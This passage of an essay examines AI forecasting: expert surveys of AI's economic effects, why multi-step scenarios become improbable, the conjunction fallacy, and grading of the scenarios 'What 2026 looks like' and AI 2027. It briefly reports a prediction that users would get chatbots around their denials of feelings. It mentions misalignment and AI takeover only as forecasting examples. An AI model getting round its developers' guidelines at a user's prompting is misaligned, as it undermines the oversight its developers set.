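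Skipping the intermediate steps can also make a forecast too cautious. The effect of AI coding tools depends on which stage of software production they improve, so someone who looks only at the flat use of new applications might wrongly decide that the tools don't matter. In the model used by Demirer and colleagues, a small improvement to a late stage can raise final output by more than a large improvement to an early one, because less human work remains between that stage and the user. If AI learned to review code and prepare releases reliably, some of the backlog could be cleared quickly. At each step, the forecaster should therefore name the human task that currently limits output and estimate when AI will be able to do it.

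### What economists expect from very capable AI

Nobody has a record of the whole economy as detailed as GitHub's, so the best evidence includes a good deal of expert judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. The main results treat the AI company staff and policy researchers as one group of 52 AI experts.

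Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, autonomous laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that a human driver can.
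- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, so the definition already ruled out two of the usual obstacles to deployment, high cost and unreliability. That left respondents to think mainly about regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work.

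Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave them 45.0%, about 42% and 12.6%, and the public gave them 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%.

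Respondents then forecast the American economy, first based on everything they believed and then assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050, with the unconditional figure before the one for the rapid scenario. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049.

| Group | GDP growth | Adults working or seeking work | Wealth held by richest 10% of households |
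|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75.0% |
| General public | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% | 75.0% → 80.0% |

These would be large changes, but the United States has had similar figures before. Growth averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Fewer than 60% of adults were in the labour force before women entered paid work in large numbers.

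Only part of the expected fall in the labour force comes from AI, because the population is also ageing. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected 59.2% participation in 2050. The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals roughly 11 million people out of about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. They rounded this down to 10 million.

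Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. Economists expected the share to rise to 10.1% in 2030, and to only 24.2% in the rapid scenario. They also expected trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to hold back growth.

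Only about 3% of the experts invited to take the survey completed it, and the final group of economists included just two from the list of famous economists. The survey pages prominently displayed charts of past data, which may have pulled forecasts towards historical averages. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than these respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

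### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Two economists who forecast different growth rates might disagree about how good AI will become, or about what AI of a given capability would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they disagree mostly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues could test this because their respondents gave both a probability for each scenario and forecasts that assumed it.

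They used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts according to where it comes from. The spread has two sources, since growth could vary within a given scenario and average growth also differs from one scenario to another. The researchers divided each of these again, into the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed and the disagreement between forecasters. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares were:

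| | Individual forecasters' uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI thus accounted for 16.1% of the spread, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3%. For labour force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% and 0.2%.

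A rough calculation with the survey's own figures shows where this result comes from. An economist at the lower quartile gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20.0%. The median forecast was growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and about 2.3% in the other two combined. The difference in probability therefore changes expected growth by about

(0.200 − 0.067) × (3.3 − 2.3) ≈ 0.13 percentage points

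When economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points. Even in the slow scenario, the spread was 0.7 points.

The result depends on who answered. By the same calculation, if these economists had expected growth of 30% in the rapid scenario, the difference in probability would have changed expected growth by 3.7 points, and disagreement about AI would have mattered far more. So Cunningham could still be right about the disagreement between mainstream economists and people who expect explosive economic growth, few of whom seem to have been in the sample.

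Some disagreement about AI may also have been misclassified, because one respondent might have imagined far more capable systems than another when both assumed "rapid" progress. The researchers doubt this happened often, because most written explanations that departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

The 78.7% may matter most to a scenario writer, who could predict AI capabilities perfectly and still be wrong about the economy. Economists who assumed rapid progress typically gave a 10% chance that growth up to 2030 would be below 1.2% and a 10% chance that it would be above 5.5%.

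### The case for much larger effects

People who expect much larger effects note that economies need workers and researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI could do both jobs, some of the extra output could pay for more computers and robots, which would produce still more output and inventions. Karger and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek's review of models in which this loop makes the growth rate rise, and Davidson's discussion of growth reaching around 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with 20 years at the economists' 3.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

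Supporters of this view also argue that AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because people had to redesign factories to use the motors, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might help to install itself. As Sarma and colleagues describe the argument, such systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their deployment, while competition would push firms and countries to adopt them quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the survey respondents who forecast the highest growth often expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

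Job forecasts differ just as much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the survey expected 6% in 2030 even with rapid progress. Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

In the coding study's model, human work limits output only as long as some stage, such as reviewing, still needs people. Sceptics of explosive growth expect that some essential task will need people for a long time, or that factories and power stations will become the limit instead. Explosive growth would require AI and robots to remove nearly all of these limits.

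Current data cannot settle this, because existing systems still depend on people. But the coding results show that an AI tool can do much of the work and still have little effect on what reaches users. A forecaster who writes a scenario with 30% growth should therefore explain when people stopped reviewing AI's work, who allowed it, and where the machines and electricity came from. A forecaster who writes one with 3% growth should name the tasks people still do and explain why AI cannot do them.

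### From economic effects to politics

The chain continues after AI has changed the economy, because voters and governments respond. Expert opinion may be a poor guide to their response. When Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, even though the two groups' economic forecasts were fairly similar. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% of them supported.

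No group thought any of the policies was likely to become law by the end of 2026. The median economist gave universal basic income and the job guarantee less than a 1% chance, and a huge federal AI programme 15%. But many respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make such policies more likely, and some thought basic income would become inevitable.

A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect major legislation only after many voters have lost work or know somebody who has. The new laws might slow deployment, for example by taxing the electricity that AI uses, or they might make people more willing to accept it by protecting their incomes. Either kind of law would change how quickly firms adopt the next generation of AI, so the forecaster has to include it in the state before starting the next step.

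## If a detailed path is almost certainly wrong, why write one?

Every step of a scenario adds claims about technology, firms, voters and governments, and each claim is another chance to be wrong. By the chain rule from the commuter example, the probability of a whole scenario is the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The whole path then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At 80% a step, it falls to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, a writer would need to be about 93% sure of each, which is hard to justify when a step covers a year of world politics. *AI 2027* has fifteen dated entries from mid-2025 to October 2027, so its whole path would have a probability of about 21% at 90% an entry and under 4% at 80%.

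Critics can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the overall probabilities of a scenario's events, as if the earlier events didn't affect the later ones. This usually gives a number that is too low. For example, the commuter's bus is late on 30% of all mornings, and it snows before 20% of them. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of snow and a late bus, but the true figure is 16% because snow makes buses late.

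Whether a detailed path is almost certainly wrong also depends on which of its claims count. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to say what was most likely on the important points, such as misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details that it knew were unlikely. If each of ten steps also contains one invented detail with a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability of the story exactly as written drops from 35% to about 1 in 29 billion. But if nothing later depends on those details, the outline, which is what most readers want to know about, still has a 35% chance of being right.

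Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. Collier (2026) interviewed him five years later for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He told her that a detailed story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, but that he thinks it is valuable anyway.

### How an unlikely story can be a best guess

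If you roll a die with four green faces and two red ones ten times, the most likely exact sequence is ten greens, which has a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Ten greens is therefore the best single sequence to bet on, even though the bet would lose about 98% of the time.

Kokotajlo also judged a scenario by comparison, asking only that no equally detailed alternative be clearly more plausible. He admitted that he often found his own next step implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better. He challenged anyone who later held the errors against him to produce a more accurate story that they had written in 2021, in similar detail. This is a fair reply to a critic who picks out one wrong event, but a weaker one to somebody who thinks nobody can forecast this field five years ahead, because that person had no reason to write a rival story. Very few people wrote one, and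 the best of a handful of forecasts may still be a poor guide.

Dates cause a further confusion, because a forecaster can have two different best guesses about when something will happen. The team explains them in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The modal year is the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. They differ when a forecaster thinks that something could well happen soon but might also take decades, as in this made-up forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI):

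| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 13% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although she thinks there is an 87% chance that it will arrive in another year or not at all. Her median arrival date is the end of 2030.

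*AI 2027* was in a similar position when it was published in April 2025, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. In the made-up forecast, AGI likewise has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, later compared the 2027 date, which was a mode, with the output of a newer model that used median settings. That comparison exaggerates how much a forecaster has changed his mind. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's own median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. Measuring from 2027 instead would give a shift of eight years.

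Some readers thought the authors should have chosen 2029 or 2030, nearer the middle of their estimates. A writer who is forecasting only a date can reasonably give the most likely year, if they say that is what it is. But in a story, the date affects everything else. Two more years would give Congress time to pass laws and China time to build chip factories. A scenario set at the fast end of its authors' expectations may therefore understate how much governments and rivals would do.

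### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

Readers rarely multiply probabilities when they judge a story, and extra detail can make it seem more likely to them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

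Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of these 75 students, 57% still gave the feminist bank teller a higher rating. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

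The researchers then tried forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The table shows the average (geometric mean) of each group's answers, and the last row shows the average for 245 students who answered a similar question.

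| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption (cause: dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are to happen. The forecasters may have started with the high chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion and reduced it too little to account for the small chance of an invasion. Step-by-step scenarios make the same mistake easy. Their writers deliberately judge each step on the assumption that the last one happened, and a reader who finds every step plausible can forget to multiply the probabilities.

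Stating a motive also makes an event seem more likely. The researchers told 171 students about a smuggler under police investigation and had them rank what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although he could have had many other motives. The AI Futures Project tells scenario writers to give a reason whenever an actor behaves oddly. This is good advice because it lets readers check the writer's thinking, but the reason may also make the odd behaviour seem more likely than it is.

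Two essays, *Conjunction Fallacy* and *Burdensome Details*, apply this evidence to futurists. *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each detail came from, and its example is a prediction that names China in an arms race. *AI 2027* would pass part of this test. It chose China as the main rival because of China's computing power, AI companies and intelligence agencies, but it had much less evidence for placing the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027.

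The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem among political experts, who gave an outcome a higher probability after breaking it down into the separate ways it could happen. Suppose an analyst gives a government a 70% chance of surviving the year and a 30% chance of falling. A colleague then asks her separately about a lost confidence vote, a coalition split, a scandal and a resignation over ill health. Each seems plausible while she considers it, so she gives each one 15%. If the four are mutually exclusive, they add up to a 60% chance that the government falls, but she has not lowered her 70% for survival, so her probabilities total 130%.

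Writers are at least as likely as their readers to become overconfident in a detailed scenario. In its post on scrutinising policy with scenarios, the AI Futures Project team concedes that writing can produce "illusory confidence". A writer who has made most of a story concrete may feel surer of it while still being confused about the parts he skipped. The team also mentions the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate an event as more likely if it is easy to imagine. Someone who has spent half a year on one scenario can imagine it far more easily than the thousands that nobody wrote.

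The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation, though. The forecasters who read only about the diplomatic break may not have considered an invasion of Poland. The others were reminded of the possibility, so their estimate may have been better. This explanation doesn't apply to the answers about Linda, because each of those students saw both statements. But it suggests that although a scenario can inflate a probability, it can sometimes correct one that was too low.

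### What an unlikely path can still teach

Kokotajlo defends the method partly on these grounds. He told Collier that when people force themselves to write a possibility out in full, they may find it more plausible than they expected, or less.

A view of the future becomes less plausible when the writer cannot fix the plot holes in a story based on it. In the 2021 post, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asks somebody to describe the world and its GDP in every year until an intelligence explosion. He says that he could not write even one consistent version, except for a ridiculously fast one. Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy gradually over twenty years, but cannot describe a believable year ten, has found a gap in that view. This is useful even if no particular version of year ten is likely. A single failed draft proves little, since the next might work. The *AI 2027* team's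 long search for an ending in which humanity survives a much slower solution to the safety problem is better evidence, though only about the paths that the team thought of.

A forecaster can write out a prediction and still miss a problem with it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario describes in some detail how the AI assistants of 2026 play video games with their users. He has since realised that this would be very expensive, because an AI system has to process a constant stream of images to play most games, and that a company would earn little extra revenue from it. He wished he had done more "napkin math" on the business side.

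When a story makes an outcome seem more plausible, part of the change can be justified by logic. An outcome is at least as probable as any one path that leads to it:

P(outcome) ≥ P(path)

Suppose a sceptic gives AI takeover a 1% chance. She then reads a ten-step path to it and gives each step a 70% chance, given the steps before it. The path therefore has a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. She must either raise her 1% to at least 2.8% or lower her estimate for at least one step. The argument works even though the path has about a 97% chance of being wrong.

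But the calculation is only as good as the probabilities assigned to the steps. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance, the path has a probability of about 0.1%, and the sceptic can keep her original view. The experiments suggest that her initial estimates may well be too high, because the story gives her a cause for every event.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge how likely something is, partly because people overestimate the chance of an outcome that requires a series of likely steps and underestimate the chance of one that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step will fail 65% of the time, although no single step seems likely to fail.

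Scenarios can also help people find out what they disagree about. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that people argue about AI in abstractions, such as whether its "takeoff" will be fast or slow, or whether the world will be "unipolar", with one dominant power, or "multipolar", with several. Two people can both say "slow takeoff" and mean quite different futures. If each writes a story, they can look for the first month in which the stories differ. *AI 2027* planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Even an improbable story can reveal a useful disagreement, as long as the disputed point would also matter in other futures. For example, two readers who discover that they disagree about whether Congress would ever restrict a leading AI company have learned something useful, even if no real company ever resembles OpenBrain.

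But the format can start arguments about details that do not matter. The AI Futures Project admits that readers cannot tell from a story which parts its writers are confident about, or which parts the rest depends on. It points out that nobody wants to read a sentence that begins "Then, with 38% probability", and recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements instead. These help only the readers who read them.

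### The question about how chatbots describe themselves

Kokotajlo's main example of the method's value is the chatbot passage he reached by working year by year. He called it "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist idea, because it concerns how chatbots will come to describe themselves and their place in the world. He told Collier that nobody was asking about this in 2021.

In the 2026 entry of his scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that users would be bored by chatbots that denied having feelings and would learn to get around the denials. The chatbots would instead talk about what was painful or pleasurable for them, call the system rigged, and wish for a world in which humans and AIs lived in harmony. As a compromise, some companies would make their chatbots first warn users that all this was speculative.

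By 2026 he considered the prediction partly right. Companies had started with flat denials, as he expected, and some had since moved to more distinctive personalities. He conceded he had probably given market forces too much weight. Collier thought xAI and Anthropic had originally chosen their chatbots' characters out of conviction. He had also failed to foresee that people's posts about strange conversations with chatbots would become training data and reinforce the behaviour.

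So the question was more valuable than the answer. It was also more valuable than much of the surrounding story, such as the divided internet, because it arises in any future where many people talk to chatbots. In the same entry, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet, with its own email client and payment processor. A reader in 2021 could have asked how this network would attract enough engineers. That question would also have been new, but its answer would have been useless because the network was never built.

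A new question depends only on the conditions that give rise to it. If each step in a ten-step path has a 90% chance of happening, the full path has a 35% chance. A question that comes up after step three depends on at most the first three steps, which have a 73% chance of all happening. The chance is higher still if the question depends on only one of them.

### What does require a likely path

Some uses of a scenario depend on its probability, and for these it helps little to know that the story is consistent. A student might give up a medical degree because *AI 2027* has AI surpassing doctors within two years. That decision relies on the story's speed, and would be a mistake in most of the futures that the scenario's authors thought possible. An investor who buys shares because of the story needs it to be right about several things at once, including the date, the winning company and the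 government's response.

*AI 2027* states predictive accuracy as its goal but also calls the task impossible. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go if it began in 2027, and points out that the American military still benefits from gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. The comparison supports some uses of the scenario better than others. A war game might show that a fleet would run out of missiles in the third week, which is worth knowing even if the real war took a different course. But it would not show whether or when the war will start.

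A forecaster needs ordinary probability estimates for that. Kokotajlo encourages everyone to make them and describes scenario writing as a complement to them. Scenarios can supply questions for forecasters to estimate. One question from the chatbot passage is whether a leading company will let its chatbot claim to feel pain by the end of a given year. Forecasters can put a probability on that without accepting anything else in the story, then check at the end of the year whose estimate was closest.

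## How accurate have step-by-step scenarios been?

Most of the period covered by *What 2026 looks like* has now passed, as has the first year and a half of *AI 2027*. Checking a scenario takes more judgement than checking a forecast such as "a 20% chance by December", because someone has to pick the predictions out of the prose, decide what each one meant, and decide whether it came true.

### The 2021 scenario, year by year

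The blog post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) assesses Kokotajlo's first scenario. It lists everything in the entries for 2022 to 2024 that could pass for a meaningful prediction. For example, it includes "The hype is building" as a prediction about 2022.

| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect | Share totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
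| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post's own total row reads 19, 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 19, 9 and 7.

The share of correct predictions falls further into the future, as one would expect when each step builds on errors in earlier ones. If partly correct predictions count as half, the decline is less steep, from 83% to 70% to 56%.

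But 35 predictions are too few to be sure that the fall in accuracy is real. If someone randomly assigned nine of the 25 grades for 2022 and 2024 to 2022, at least seven of the nine would be "totally correct" about 11% of the time, so chance alone could produce the gap. The predictions also depend on one another. A writer who misjudges demand for AI in 2024 will probably get the hype, the number of users and the chip shortage wrong together, so one error of judgement counts as three mistakes.

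The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. The grader changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who did not check every item and does not endorse every score. The post reports an average correctness of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the scores in its table average 1.34.

The grader also used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average, a large gap on a two-point scale. The model had no web access and made some odd mistakes, such as grading a prediction for 2030. But it also found two predictions that the human had missed, so even the count of 35 predictions depends on the grader.

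People also disagree about whether particular predictions came true. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The grader counted this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it among his misses because companies did train some bigger models that year. Both judgments are defensible, since Kokotajlo never defined "substantially".

The grader praised the 2021 forecast that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader pointed to Grok-2, which xAI trained in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The forecast that many new chip factories would ease the shortage in 2024 did badly. By the grader's count, seven factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind.

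### Kokotajlo's own review

When Kokotajlo went through the scenario again with Collier in 2026, he was proudest of the order in which he had placed the main technical changes: text predictors would become chatbots, then chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents that work together in what he called "bureaucracies". He said he had reasoned from what the existing technology could obviously be used for next, and that he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

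He also forecast revenue well. The scenario has AI companies earning enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so, and Collier noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026. He now puts the number in the billions.

He agreed that he had been wrong about chip factories. Most planned factories ran late, and the shortage worsened, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. He also conceded that most of his storylines about AI propaganda and game-playing assistants were wrong.

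Collier suggested that the missed forecast about factories was part of a pattern in which people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long anything physical takes. Kokotajlo disagreed. He had also forecast that there would be no self-driving cars and no visible effect of AI on economic growth by 2026, and neither forecast overestimates how fast the physical world changes. One missed forecast about factories isn't enough to show who is right, but it matters for *AI 2027*, whose race ending has AI systems build a robot economy within a few years.

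Collier then asked how much this record should make her trust *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo said somewhat, but not completely. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the earlier scenario, which makes forecasting easier. But it passes through more technological changes, including AI taking over AI research, and he thought this made forecasting harder. His correct forecasts of chatbots and agents extended systems that already existed in some form, whereas the later part of *AI 2027* depends on systems that nobody has observed.

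### Had insiders expected all this anyway?

If most people working on large language models already believed what Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the scenario's success is stronger evidence that their shared view was accurate than that his method works.

The 2025 grading contains a clue. Its author rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that experts already agreed on it and 3 meant that it was speculative but followed a trend. The grader then multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, which averaged 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness gives the typical difficulty of the predictions that earned points:

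3.37 / 1.43 ≈ 2.4

Kokotajlo earned most of his points for claims somewhere between expert consensus and the continuation of a trend. Every prediction the grader marked totally wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. However, the grader judged difficulty in 2025, when ideas from 2021 could easily look more obvious than they were at the time.

Kokotajlo's sources support the same conclusion. He told Collier that he had projected the growth in model size by extending a trend from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Soon after publishing the post, he added a note saying that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. But Collier remembered few people saying in 2021 that AI revenue would cover the cost of training so soon.

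The post was probably close to the default view among the few people who expected language models to keep improving as they got larger, and far from what almost everyone else believed. Someone who asked that group in 2021 might have learned most of what the scenario got right about technology, but would have been less likely to get a dated sequence of events or to learn what the group's view implied for firms and governments. The scenario was also weaker on firms and governments. The grader skimmed the results and had the impression that the technical predictions had generally done better than the social ones.

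### The pace multiplier

Marking each prediction right or wrong heavily penalizes a scenario whose events happen in the right order but a few months late. For *AI 2027*, the authors therefore use a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed of progress in the scenario. If a milestone takes 10 months in the scenario and 20 months in reality, the multiplier is 0.5.

They also use it to revise their forecasts. They first check whether events are roughly following the story or going somewhere else entirely. If events are on the same path, the authors estimate how fast they are moving and stretch or shrink the remaining dates to match:

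revised date = start + (date in the scenario − start) / multiplier

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal. In their calculation, the authors take the beginning of 2027 as the date at which the scenario automates coding. With a multiplier of 0.75, the revised date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

which is the summer of 2027. With 0.6 it would be early 2028, about seven months later. The starting figure matters as well. In the story, OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March 2027. Using March instead of January would move the first answer to about October. The authors' milestone is a little easier than a superhuman coder, so an earlier date is reasonable, but the formula looks more exact than it is.

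It also assumes that real progress will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up sharply once AI does much of the research, so real progress that runs at three-quarters of the scenario's pace in 2025 could later fall much further behind or catch up.

### AI 2027's grades for 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gave the first full set of grades. It estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

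The mean and median of the 15 individual multipliers were higher, at 75% and 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors therefore averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. This made their forecast look less accurate, but it made sense not to let computing power dominate the result, because they were mainly uncertain about what AI systems would be able to do with a given amount of it.

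| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
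| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Rising from early 2025 | By late 2025, about where the authors had thought it started |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph the team shared in April 2025 contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than a central path from the model behind the graph, but much slower than the curve readers saw. The higher grade fairly measures the model's accuracy, while the lower grade, 0.66, is the relevant one for a reader who relied on the graph in 2025.

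The research speed-up got the lowest grade, 17%. A co-author explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, appeared after *AI 2027*. To take invented figures, suppose a scenario has AI making research 10% faster at the start and 30% faster a year later. When the year is up, the forecaster learns that AI gave no help at the start and now makes research 10% faster. AI's contribution has grown by 10 percentage points, half the predicted 20, but measured from the scenario's starting figure it has not grown at all. The AI Futures Project thought the grade was arguably unfair for this reason.

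The authors also went through the text sentence by sentence and found that most of the events it described had happened on schedule. They had correctly predicted that AI agents that order food or add up expenses would struggle to find users, while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year.

Some of these successes were easy. The passage about companies writing documents that specify how a model should behave was already true in April 2025, as the authors admit. Other predictions were vague enough to be hard to get wrong. One reader asked how often companies had to update a model for it to count as "frequently", and complained that the team had graded its claim about the leading company's advantage without naming the company.

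The error in the size of OpenBrain's lead may matter more than its single line in the table suggests, because every later step depends on that lead. A pace multiplier can't capture this kind of error, since a closer race is a different situation rather than a slower version of the same one.

At least one outside check was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That took six months from publication instead of five, so progress ran at about 0.83 times the predicted pace. The check's author noted that these early predictions were the easiest to check.

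### The regrading in August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. Its main figure is 75%.

The rise from 65% to 75% may not mean that AI progress had sped up, because the two gradings used different lists of items. For the new grading, the team dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company because there was too little data, and split the research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal AI systems.

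The AI Futures Project was less satisfied with the story's account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power. The team had seen no sign of this. Its largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase, but the team felt that AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. The team may be right, but an outside grader would have less reason to excuse a missed prediction.

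Some details held up well. The story puts China's best models about six months behind America's, close to the seven-month estimate the team cited. The team also still considered 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of computing power.

Kokotajlo gave the multiplier little weight in his own forecast. A pace of 75% implied automated coding in mid-2027, and he moved his estimate one month earlier in response. He was more impressed that three other methods, based on time horizons, revenue and programmers' productivity, gave similar dates. However, he had supplied the assumptions for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

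### The predictions for the end of 2026

The scenario has the leading company's revenue reaching $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic seems to have passed that level by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relied on a single source.

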